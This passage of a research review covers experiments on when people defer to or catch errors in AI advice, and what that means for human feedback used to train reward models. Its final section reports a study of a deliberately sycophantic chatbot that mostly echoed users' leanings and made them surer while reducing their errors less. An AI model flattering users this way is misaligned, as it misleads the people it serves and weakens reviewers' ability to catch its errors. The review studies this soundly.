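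Two features of the design make the trait results harder to interpret. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it. Catching an error on these puzzles also more or less requires solving them, and intelligence directly helps people do that. On a question about a medicine, a less intelligent person with the medicine's packet might do better than a more intelligent person without it.

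Trust comes closest to the pattern that would damage feedback, since more trusting people both consulted the assistant more and adopted more of its wrong answers. But in the second experiment they also followed it more in general, which suggests that they accepted advice more readily, not necessarily that they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Intelligence affected whether people caught errors but had no clear effect on how often they consulted. The traits were nearly unrelated in the first experiment, where no correlation was stronger than 0.19, so the most trusting participants were mostly not the least intelligent ones.

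A tendency to leave decisions to others, called "buckpassing", may also matter. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025), 810 volunteers judged ten statements about food, such as that pregnant women should eat for two, and could reveal ChatGPT's verdict and then its explanation. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong. People with high buckpassing scores looked at the verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for those with low scores. They also spent less time on the explanations, about 0.4 seconds less for each point on a 12-point scale, compared with an average of 14 seconds.

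These differences are small, and the first was no longer significant (p = 0.06) after Mei and colleagues adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and views of AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly between decision styles either. People who rated their knowledge of nutrition as average or worse consulted the AI more than those who rated it above average, but people with graduate education also consulted it more than those who had not gone to college.

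### Paying people to check

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether motivation changes how well people catch errors. Of its 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20.0%.

Higher suspicion alone could explain this, but it should also have led them to reject more of the right advice. The table gives the rejection rates for wrong and right advice in each experiment. The last column shows sensitivity, calculated from these rates by counting rejected wrong advice as hits and rejected right advice as false alarms.

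| Experiment and condition | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, laboratory | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.6 |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.2 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.1 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 |

With pay and feedback, people rejected more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice. They also got more puzzles right without the assistant (64.2% compared with 42.4%), which suggests they were working the answers out. With only 30 seconds, participants could not tell right advice from wrong, although some of the apparent rejections may be puzzles on which they ran out of time.

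This is the best evidence in the three experiments that circumstances matter as much as the person. Pay and feedback were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been about equally able, yet the group that received them was much better at catching errors. A developer therefore can't conclude from an uncritical rating that the rater is incapable of doing better. But even the group with pay and feedback adopted 57.7% of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave also combined the two incentives, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from learning, puzzle by puzzle, that the assistant was often wrong.

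### Whether overconfidence keeps weak reasoners from deferring

*Knowing About Knowing* predicted that people who overrate themselves would rely less on AI, and tested this with 249 participants. They answered logic questions, saw advice from an AI that was right about two thirds of the time, and could then change their answers. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated correctly and 50% for those who underestimated. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, overestimators switched only 27% of the time, compared with 58% for accurate estimators. This looks like good evidence that overconfidence makes people less likely to defer to AI, including when it is right.

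The measure is partly circular, however, because people were estimating their final score, which depended on whether they took the advice. Suppose two people would each get two questions right alone, and both expect to finish with four. The AI offers each of them two more right answers. The one who accepts finishes with four and counts as accurate, while the one who refuses finishes with two and counts as overconfident. Rejecting good advice can therefore make people look overconfident even if overconfidence did not cause them to reject it.

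The overestimators also tended to give in to wrong advice. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer only 27% of the time, compared with 67% for the underestimators. These figures are rough because each person received only about two wrong pieces of advice, but they suggest that the overestimators were bad at telling when to follow the AI, and that they both rejected correct advice and followed wrong advice.

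*Knowing About Knowing* also tested a tutorial that showed people their mistakes. After it, the share of disagreements with the AI that overestimators resolved correctly rose from 27% to 41%, while the share for underestimators fell from 68% to 44%. At least part of this is probably regression to the mean. People who score low on six questions through bad luck are more likely to have overestimated their score, and people who score high through good luck are more likely to have underestimated theirs, so both groups would move towards the average even without a tutorial.

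Later work suggests that chatbots change how people judge themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on logic questions like those in law school admission tests. In the first, people using a language model scored about three points higher than they would be expected to without one, but still overestimated their scores by about four points. The usual Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, shrank or disappeared. If all chatbot users overrate themselves to a similar degree, overconfidence can't do much to make the weakest in particular less likely to defer.

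The source of the confidence probably matters too. People who are sure of their own reasoning have a reason to reject an AI answer that conflicts with it, but people who feel sure because a fluent assistant explained the answer to them do not. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when they had the assistant, but this added confidence seems unlikely to have made them resist its answers.

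### Quiz teams that commit to an answer first

Experts who answer before seeing the AI's suggestion behave very differently from Shaw and Nave's participants. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, but the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

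Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. That rate makes teams look more resistant to wrong advice than they were, because in 604 of the 666 cases where a team began with the right answer, at least one AI agreed with it. In the other 62 cases, where neither AI agreed, teams gave up their right answer 8 times (12.9%), which is still low compared with Shaw and Nave's first experiment. There, people would have given roughly 46 right answers in every 100 consultations without the assistant's wrong advice, which led them to give up about 27 of those, well over half.

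Several differences could explain the gap. The quiz players were experts, they discussed each answer among themselves, and they had two AIs whose disagreements could alert them to a mistake. They had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. We can't tell from the tournaments which of these differences mattered most, because all of them applied to every team.

The teams' more common mistake was to keep a wrong answer when an AI had offered the right one, which happened 3.9% of the time. Teams that were sure of their wrong answer did this in 16.9% of cases, and unsure teams in 1.1%. When one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases, so agreement from an AI can entrench a mistake that people have already made.

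Gor and colleagues conclude that a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. Middling teams best balanced the two kinds of mistake, while one strong team took too little advice and one weak team took too much. Those examples fit the idea that weaker people defer more, even if stronger people were no better overall at deciding when to defer. With only nine teams, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link between the two skills could easily go undetected. They also report in an appendix that high-skill players were better calibrated than low-skill ones, with gaps of 8% and 22%, which is hard to reconcile with the main conclusion.

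A second part of the game shows that expertise can lead to too little deference. AI teammates could answer questions before the humans did, and their wrong answers lost the team points, but teams could mute them. Eight of the nine teams gained from muting. The ninth, a strong team, muted its AIs too readily and missed points the AIs would have won.

Over the rounds, teams became much better at picking the right AI when the two disagreed on the hardest questions. But despite their subject expertise, players did not always attend to the most useful signs. The best predictor of which AI they would choose was a surface feature, the presence of quotation marks in its explanation, whereas the best predictor of which AI was right was how well its explanation showed an understanding of the question.

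### Losing the answer "I don't know"

People who don't know whether an AI is right could also decline to answer. This would help oversight, since a rater who skips a question at least adds no error. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline when AI advice is available. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of the questions wrong.

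In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the model. In a replication with prerecorded answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions without payment for accuracy, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and those with it got 9.2%. Where the researchers asked about confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. The group with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right without it.

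Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In the third experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, with a reminder beside every question. With these incentives, those with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. Under the payment rule, they would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, while those without AI would have lost about 3 cents. People declined about as rarely in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically.

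Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants received no feedback, so they didn't know that, and many would have had good experiences with other chatbots. Answering could have seemed reasonable to them. It would have been justified more often with newer models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on one of the six questions but were frequently right on the others, which The Next Web doesn't mention. The fall in accuracy is therefore mostly due to the choice of model. The sharp drop in "I don't know" responses shows how readily people treat an available answer as good enough.

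The experiments compare conditions rather than kinds of people, but the size of the effect is still evidence about who defers. Without payment, participants in the second experiment asked for advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions and hardly ever declined to answer, which makes a distinct group of heavy deferrers unlikely. The average person also missed the errors on questions like these, so replacing the heavy deferrers with typical users would not have helped much.

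### How a half-wrong assistant differs from a real one

Half of the assistant's answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments were wrong, far more than current systems get wrong on such short puzzles. The experimenters had to give even GPT-4o, now an old model, hidden instructions to make it fail that often. This gave them enough errors to study. Because they assigned the errors at random, their comparisons between right and wrong advice are sound, but the share of errors that people catch may differ in everyday use.

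Everyday users may well catch fewer errors than the participants did, because they see errors less often. The feedback in the third experiment clearly showed that the assistant was unreliable, but with a system that is right 99 times in 100, people would mostly learn from the same feedback to follow it.

The kind of error matters too. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave the wrong answer people are most likely to reach themselves, so its errors were unusually tempting, but anyone who slowed down could check them with simple arithmetic. A strong model's remaining errors probably occur more often on hard questions, where slowing down may not be enough to catch them.

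If an assistant gives one wrong answer in 100 and people adopt 73% of its errors, they adopt a wrong answer in fewer than one consultation in 100. But a developer who relied on the same people to flag errors would miss nearly three quarters of them, assuming people approve the answers they adopt. None of these experiments tested that assumption, because participants gave their own answers and never rated the AI's.

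## Checking experiments: who catches errors in AI output

People who review AI output for a developer usually judge whether a given answer is right without solving the problem themselves. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) recreated this kind of work with 2,784 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, in the United States.

Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a claim above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the worker marked as correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 the rest of its supply chain.) The researchers wrote the figures by hand instead of using an AI, imitating errors that language models had made on similar tables, so they knew which figures were wrong. They scored each worker on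 the last seven tables, four of which had wrong claims.

How often workers caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelt values, such as a number with a confused digit, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell of the table, which belonged to a different year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, although every screen listed those rules. Only 21% of workers accepted a correct value that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Most people can compare a number with a table, but far fewer can judge whether it was the right number to report, and catching a strong chatbot's remaining errors probably requires that judgement more often.

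At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation in an apparently unrelated survey. The timing makes their answers easier to interpret than those of Shaw and Nave's participants, who rated their trust in AI after using it. Workers who were favourable to AI missed more errors. The more sceptical half rejected more of the correct values, but still got more of the seven items right overall. The link between attitude and missed errors remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

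The other 1,554 workers had not taken the survey, and they missed about as many errors as the AI-favourable half of those who had. Beck and colleagues point out that a company recruiting in the usual way would get workers like these. An ordinary pool of raters may already check as loosely as workers who favour AI. But the unsurveyed workers' attitudes to AI are unknown, so they may not be the reason. The survey sample matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity, and only 39% came back for the task. Those who did may have been more conscientious.

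Half of the workers could earn a bonus of 75 pence by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect. Pay and feedback did have an effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but the feedback may have accounted for most of it. A small bonus that only one worker in ten can win is a weak incentive, and no bonus helps workers who don't understand the rules. Workers who saw three wrong values at the start were also no better at catching later wrong values than workers who saw three right ones.

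### Better judgement or more suspicion

The sceptics' higher scores don't establish that they judged the figures better. Four of the seven claims were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything unread would have scored 57%, and one who accepted everything would have scored 43%. Being suspicious improved scores on this test, but it would not do so on most real AI output. The invented figures below show how the ranking of two reviewers reverses as errors become rarer.

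| Reviewer | Misses | False alarms | d′ | Correct when 57% of items are wrong | Correct when 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 30% | 30% | 1.05 | 70% | 70% |
| Enthusiast | 45% | 20% | 0.97 | 66% | 79% |

The two reviewers are almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The sceptic catches 15 more of every 100 wrong answers but also rejects 10 more of every 100 right ones, so the sceptic makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than 40% of the answers are wrong.

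A reward model learns to prefer right answers only to the extent that people approve them more often than wrong ones, so for training this gap matters more than accuracy. The sceptic approves 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a gap of 40 points. The enthusiast approves 80% and 45%, a gap of 35 points, so the enthusiast's ratings are nearly as useful despite missing 50% more errors. Someone who also misses 45% of errors but has a d′ of only 0.2 approves just 53% of right answers, and that 8-point gap leaves the reward model almost nothing to learn from.

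So it matters a great deal whether AI enthusiasts have a more lenient threshold or lower sensitivity. Beck and colleagues don't calculate sensitivity (d′). The sceptics caught more errors but also raised more false alarms, so threshold must explain at least part of the difference, though sensitivity may also differ.

In another part of the same experiment, some workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a claim. They rejected fewer values, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics. A little extra typing had made people more lenient without making them less accurate. A feedback form that opens after every thumbs down could also make a chatbot's users more lenient.

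Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, did calculate d′. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half computer-generated. Each face came with a verdict, supposedly from an AI or from other people, that was right half the time. Among participants who thought the verdicts came from an AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI had a lower d′, although the link appeared on only one of the two attitude scales. This looks like evidence that AI enthusiasts have poorer judgement.

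But d′ in this experiment measures how well people told real faces from generated ones. Because the verdicts were no better than chance, following them lowers d′ even if a person's own ability to judge faces is unchanged. Someone who would get 75% of the faces right by eye has a d′ of 1.35. If they copy the verdict on every fifth face, they will get 70% right and their d′ will fall to 1.05. The enthusiasts may only have copied the verdicts more often. Pearson and colleagues found no link between attitudes to AI and response bias, but they measured bias as readiness to call faces real, not readiness to accept advice.

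Their figures on agreement are more informative. After the task, participants reported how much they had used the verdicts, whether these came from an AI or from people:

| Reported use of the verdicts | Agreed with right verdicts | Agreed with wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 74% | 50% |
| Sometimes | 77% | 43% |
| Never | 74% | 35% |

If the people who said "always" had differed only in copying more, they would also have agreed with more of the right verdicts. Assuming that people copied the verdict on a random share of faces and judged the rest by eye, we can estimate that those who said "always" copied on 24% of faces and got 66% of the rest right, while those who said "never" copied on 9% and got 71% of the rest right. By this estimate, the people who deferred most were also slightly weaker judges, the combination that would damage feedback. But the difference in accuracy is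 only about five points, and people who were struggling may have been more willing to say they had relied on the verdicts.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) also found a link between trusting AI and accepting its errors. Volunteers classified images of fictitious tissue samples, a task they could do well alone, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In the second of three experiments, the correlation between accepting wrong suggestions and expressing trust in medical AI was 0.35. This accounts for about 12% of the variation between people, so a developer who screened raters by their trust in AI would still let many uncritical ones through. Even in the group that received no warning, 82% said they had noticed the AI making errors.

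### Interfaces that raise agreement

If typing can change how much people accept, screen design probably can too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars whether the prices in German adverts were reasonable. The language model GPT-5.1 had assessed each advert, and the researchers chose adverts so that the model was correct on 75% of them. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw explanations, or separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, or both. The table compares the plainest display with the richest, with d′ calculated from the rejection rates.

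| Display | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 43.8% | 32.2% | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 35.4% | 22.6% | 0.38 | 66.9% |

The richer display made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and the two values of d′ are too close to suggest that people's judgement improved. Decisions improved because the AI was usually right. Someone who followed it every time would have scored 75%. The same change in behaviour would have made decisions worse if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time.

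Most of the effect came from adverts where the verdict from the photographs matched the verdict from the specifications. When people could see the match, they rejected only 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they couldn't. Yet matching verdicts were no more accurate, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen adverts on which the AI was right 75% of the time whether its verdicts matched or not. Both verdicts came from the same model, so neither was much of an independent check on the other. When the two verdicts conflicted, showing people the conflict did not make them more careful.

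Mishra and colleagues also found that participants hardly differed in how often they decided correctly, after accounting for chance, but that accuracy varied greatly between adverts. If that were true of AI feedback in general, choosing different reviewers would make little difference. But each person judged only 16 adverts, too few to reveal modest differences in skill, and participants with more car expertise did reject more of the wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

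### Tutors who disagree more, and teachers who defer to harsh marks

Professional training might help reviewers see errors, or it might just make them more willing to overrule a machine. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, make it possible to compare the two explanations. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the crowd workers 71.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups also judged responses with a label from an AI that was right 80% of the time:

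| Group | Rejected wrong labels | Rejected right labels | d′ | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 34.0% | 20.6% | 0.41 | 70.3% |
| Crowd workers | 24.5% | 13.4% | 0.42 | 74.2% |

The tutors rejected more labels of every kind and were no better at choosing which to reject, so their higher rejection rate on wrong labels doesn't show that they were better at catching errors. Across all versions of the display, with and without AI, the crowd workers were significantly more accurate. The tutors were also much younger, 22 on average compared with 39, so training may not be the only reason they disagreed more.

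Many of the mistakes people made after seeing a wrong AI label would have happened without it. On the items the AI labelled wrongly, tutors made the wrong judgement 51.6% of the time without seeing a label, and crowd workers 53.6%. Seeing the wrong label raised the error rate by 14 percentage points among tutors and 22 among crowd workers. Chen and colleagues also found that written explanations made people follow both wrong and right labels more often, much as the richer display did for used cars.

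The teacher experiment that Monash University publicised tests expertise less directly than its headline suggests. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, along with a list of which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, while others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2. The teachers were told that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI, and then gave their own.

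When the original mark was 3 points too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points away from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points away if they thought an AI had. They therefore corrected about half of the error in both cases. Adjusting for differences between the teachers raised the gap between the two groups to 0.30 points, or about 22% of the 1.39-point average. When the original mark was too generous, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

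According to Monash University, teachers with postgraduate degrees, younger teachers and those confident with technology are the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. But the paper's estimates measure how much more each group deferred to an AI than to a colleague. The difference was 0.44 points for teachers with a master's degree or doctorate and close to zero for those with only a bachelor's degree. A group could show a large difference because it corrected colleagues' marks especially well, even if it corrected the AI's marks no worse than anyone else, so the experiment doesn't show that the best-qualified teachers miss the most AI errors. Goulas and colleagues also advise caution because the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, such as the one by age.

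The experiment does show that people can let an error stand even when they have everything they need to correct it. The list made the fair mark easy to work out, so low ability can't explain much of the difference in how teachers responded to the AI and human labels. It is less clear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing a strict AI as competent, but they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI even when the mark was harsh. These two findings are hard to reconcile. The experiment also can't show whether teachers would have overruled correct marks, because every mark in it was wrong.

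### Experience and wrong advice in medicine

Some medical studies give better evidence that experience improves judgement itself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

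| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists' advantage looks like real sensitivity, unlike the tutors'. If these radiologists had merely been more suspicious, they would have rejected more of the right suggestions and scored lower in the middle column, but their score there was slightly higher than anyone else's. They still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

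A newer study points the same way. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* had medical students and primary care doctors diagnose ear infections with help from a made-up AI that was right 86% of the time. The students were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, and also the most likely to stick with a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. The least experienced doctors came next on both counts. Being too willing to accept the AI's advice would increase only the first kind of mistake, and being too reluctant would increase only the second, so making more of both suggests that the students were worse at telling when the AI was right.

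Several other comparisons do not establish the cause because they report mainly what happened when the AI was wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, wrong feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. The radiographers also trusted AI less, so they may have ignored more of its feedback in general. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, on collapsed lungs, draws on earlier studies to argue that correct alerts help junior doctors most and wrong ones can harm them most. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, notes that resident doctors and non-specialists may benefit from AI while accepting it less critically. We would expect these results if juniors followed the AI more whatever it suggested, as the crowd workers did with the labels on praise.

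Experts can also make mistakes by rejecting good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors examining Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can precede cancer. In 16% of cases, the doctors disregarded a correct suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it, while non-experts were more likely to correct a wrong one after a correct suggestion. Both differences were only just significant (p = 0.042).

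In the largest of these medical experiments, seeing an AI's predictions about chest X-rays did not make radiologists more accurate on average (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). Yet the AI alone outperformed about three quarters of the more than 225 radiologists who took part, according to an interview with Moehring (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*). On average, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they also treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

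People who treat the AI's prediction and their own judgment as independent count the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds, notices a shadow on the lung and decides that pneumonia is twice as likely as not. The AI has detected the same shadow and also puts the odds at two to one. Its prediction adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 67%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence will multiply the odds to four to one, or 80%. This helps explain why Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists underused the AI and were still misled by it. When the AI was confident, its predictions made radiologists more accurate, but when it was uncertain, they did worse than without it.

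Moehring also told Krass that fact-checkers in a separate experiment sometimes overruled the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was. The radiologists judged the quality of their own information about right but underestimated the AI's. Both groups rejected too much good advice, but showing the fact-checkers how often they were wrong would probably help more than telling them how good the AI was, and the reverse would hold for the radiologists.

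### Soldiers and cadets

Military personnel may be reluctant to follow AI when lives depend on the decision. In the study *Black Box Warfare*, 2,015 members of the Israeli military used a replica of a real AI targeting system. The abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion (a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice), especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. This is the opposite of the automation bias that is commonly feared. Adding explanations reduced the aversion. Such aversion needn't be poor judgement, since rejecting a target on slight doubt can be reasonable when a mistake would kill bystanders. And if explanations work as they did for used cars, personnel who saw them may have accepted more of the system's errors as well as more of its correct targets.

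Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were also less than half as likely as the general public to trust a mistaken AI, and they scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI, Defense One (2026) reports. The study compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, who had answered an earlier survey. West Point had made humans and machines a special academic theme that year, and Defense One suggests that the teaching worked. That is possible, but cadets choose to attend a military academy, and people who make that choice may approach a targeting exercise differently from the start. The comparison also covers only wrong advice, so the cadets would have done just as well by distrusting everything the AI said.

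## Surveys and choice studies: who turns to AI, and what use does to them

Across seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people with lower AI literacy were usually more receptive to AI, meaning more inclined to use it. AI literacy here means objective knowledge of AI, as measured by a multiple-choice test. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 301 people online whether those who know more about AI want to use it more, 64% said yes. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company would have aimed AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

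One of those studies comes close to measuring deference. After a 25-question test of their knowledge of AI, 234 students said how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments. The five options ranged from not using it, through rewriting its draft or checking its facts, to submitting its text unaltered. Students with lower scores chose options nearer the unaltered end, but the difference was modest. A student with 13 right answers would be about 0.4 points higher on the five-point scale than one with 21. The assignments were also hypothetical, and a student who hands in unchecked text to save time may be no worse at checking it.

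The link between AI literacy and receptivity varied a lot in strength. Literacy accounted for about 10% of the variation in receptivity in a survey of 1,006 Americans, but only about 0.5% in another survey of 1,000 people (both calculated from the reported test statistics).

Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are keener to use it because it seems magical to them. Someone who thinks judging a joke takes a sense of humour, for example, will feel awe when a machine does it, and will want to use the machine. People with lower AI literacy rated AI as less capable than others did and feared its effect on humanity more, so a higher opinion of its abilities doesn't explain their keenness. This doesn't fit the picture of a credulous user very well, since someone who doubts AI's ability has a reason to check its answers.

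If the magic explanation is right, the link should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In the last study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer an AI or a human to do various tasks. For tasks that seemed to need distinctly human qualities, people with lower literacy leaned more towards AI. For tasks that needed only abilities people also credit to machines, such as logic or calculation, the link reversed. Questions with a checkable right answer mostly resemble the second kind, so people with higher literacy may be the ones who turn to AI for them.

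### Chatbots compared with other AI tools

In another study, Tully and colleagues asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. Again, those with lower AI literacy reported more use. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth*, reanalysed the data and separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps. The table shows the factor by which the odds of reporting more frequent use change with each additional standard deviation of AI literacy. A factor of 1 would mean no link.

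| Tools | Adjusted for age, income and other traits | Adjusted as in the original study |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | 0.91 (not significant) | 0.75 |
| The other four kinds | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The link is clear for the other four kinds of AI, and mostly reflects whether people had tried a tool at all. For writing assistants, the kind most relevant to feedback on chatbots, the link depends on which traits the analysis adjusts for. Inouzhe Valdes therefore avoids calling it zero, and the safest reading is that any link is weak.

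Careless answering could produce some of this pattern. People who tick boxes at random do badly on a knowledge test, and they have an 80% chance of reporting that they have used any given tool, since four of the five boxes mean some use. Random ticking would therefore inflate reported use much more for the four less common tools, each reported by only 22–35% of participants, than for writing assistants, reported by about two thirds. A few careless participants could thus create a link between low scores and high use that is strongest for the rarer tools. The study screened people with an attention check at the start, so careless answering may explain only a little of the result.

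### What surveys of AI use leave out

Even a strong link between low AI literacy and frequent use would be weak evidence of who catches errors. A pharmacist who has no idea how a language model learns may still see at once that a chatbot has recommended a double dose of paracetamol, while a software engineer who passes the AI literacy test may miss it. AI literacy might help people guess where a system is likely to fail, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to check a particular answer.

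Reported use also differs from deference, and it may be inaccurate. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) offered people an optional chatbot for short tasks such as adding two numbers or finding a spelling mistake. People used it on 47% of the tasks, but a separate group chose AI for only 33% when asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks. On the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. Because the groups contained different people, the comparison can't show who misjudged their own use. If some people underestimate their use more than others, a survey could rank them wrongly. Yu and colleagues also counted anyone who typed a single prompt as having used AI. Some of those people were only double-checking their own answer, which is closer to the opposite of deferring.

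### A sycophantic assistant that moderated its users

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested the common fear that people use AI most where it tells them what they want to hear. They recruited 1,510 Americans and used 30 decision tasks, from dividing money with a stranger to estimating a tax bill. Each person did ten tasks. In each one, they said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or chatted with an AI for a few minutes before deciding.

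The assistant was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's first leaning. Yet the chats moved people away from that leaning. Without AI, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about one standard deviation apart, and the chats narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations. The chats also made errors slightly smaller on tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in the field, 82% of whom had predicted that the chats would push people further apart.

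A second version of the assistant had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning. With this version, 77% of the considerations supported the leaning and the moderating effect vanished, so sycophancy did affect people. The more sycophantic version reduced errors by less than the ordinary one, but it made people surer of their answers. This is a bad combination for someone reviewing AI output, because a reviewer who is sure of an answer sees no reason to check it.

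People rated the more sycophantic version of the chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. Both differences are tiny, and the second is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The comparison was between a very sycophantic assistant and a fairly sycophantic one, so it doesn't show that people would like an assistant that challenged them.

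People also didn't seek AI where it pushed them further towards their first leaning. Before each decision, they said whether they would rather chat with AI about this task or save the chat for a later one. They asked for help more often on complex tasks and on those with a right answer, and the moderating effect was no smaller on the tasks for which they wanted help. But since they were choosing which tasks to use a chat on, we can't tell from their choices who would have avoided AI altogether.

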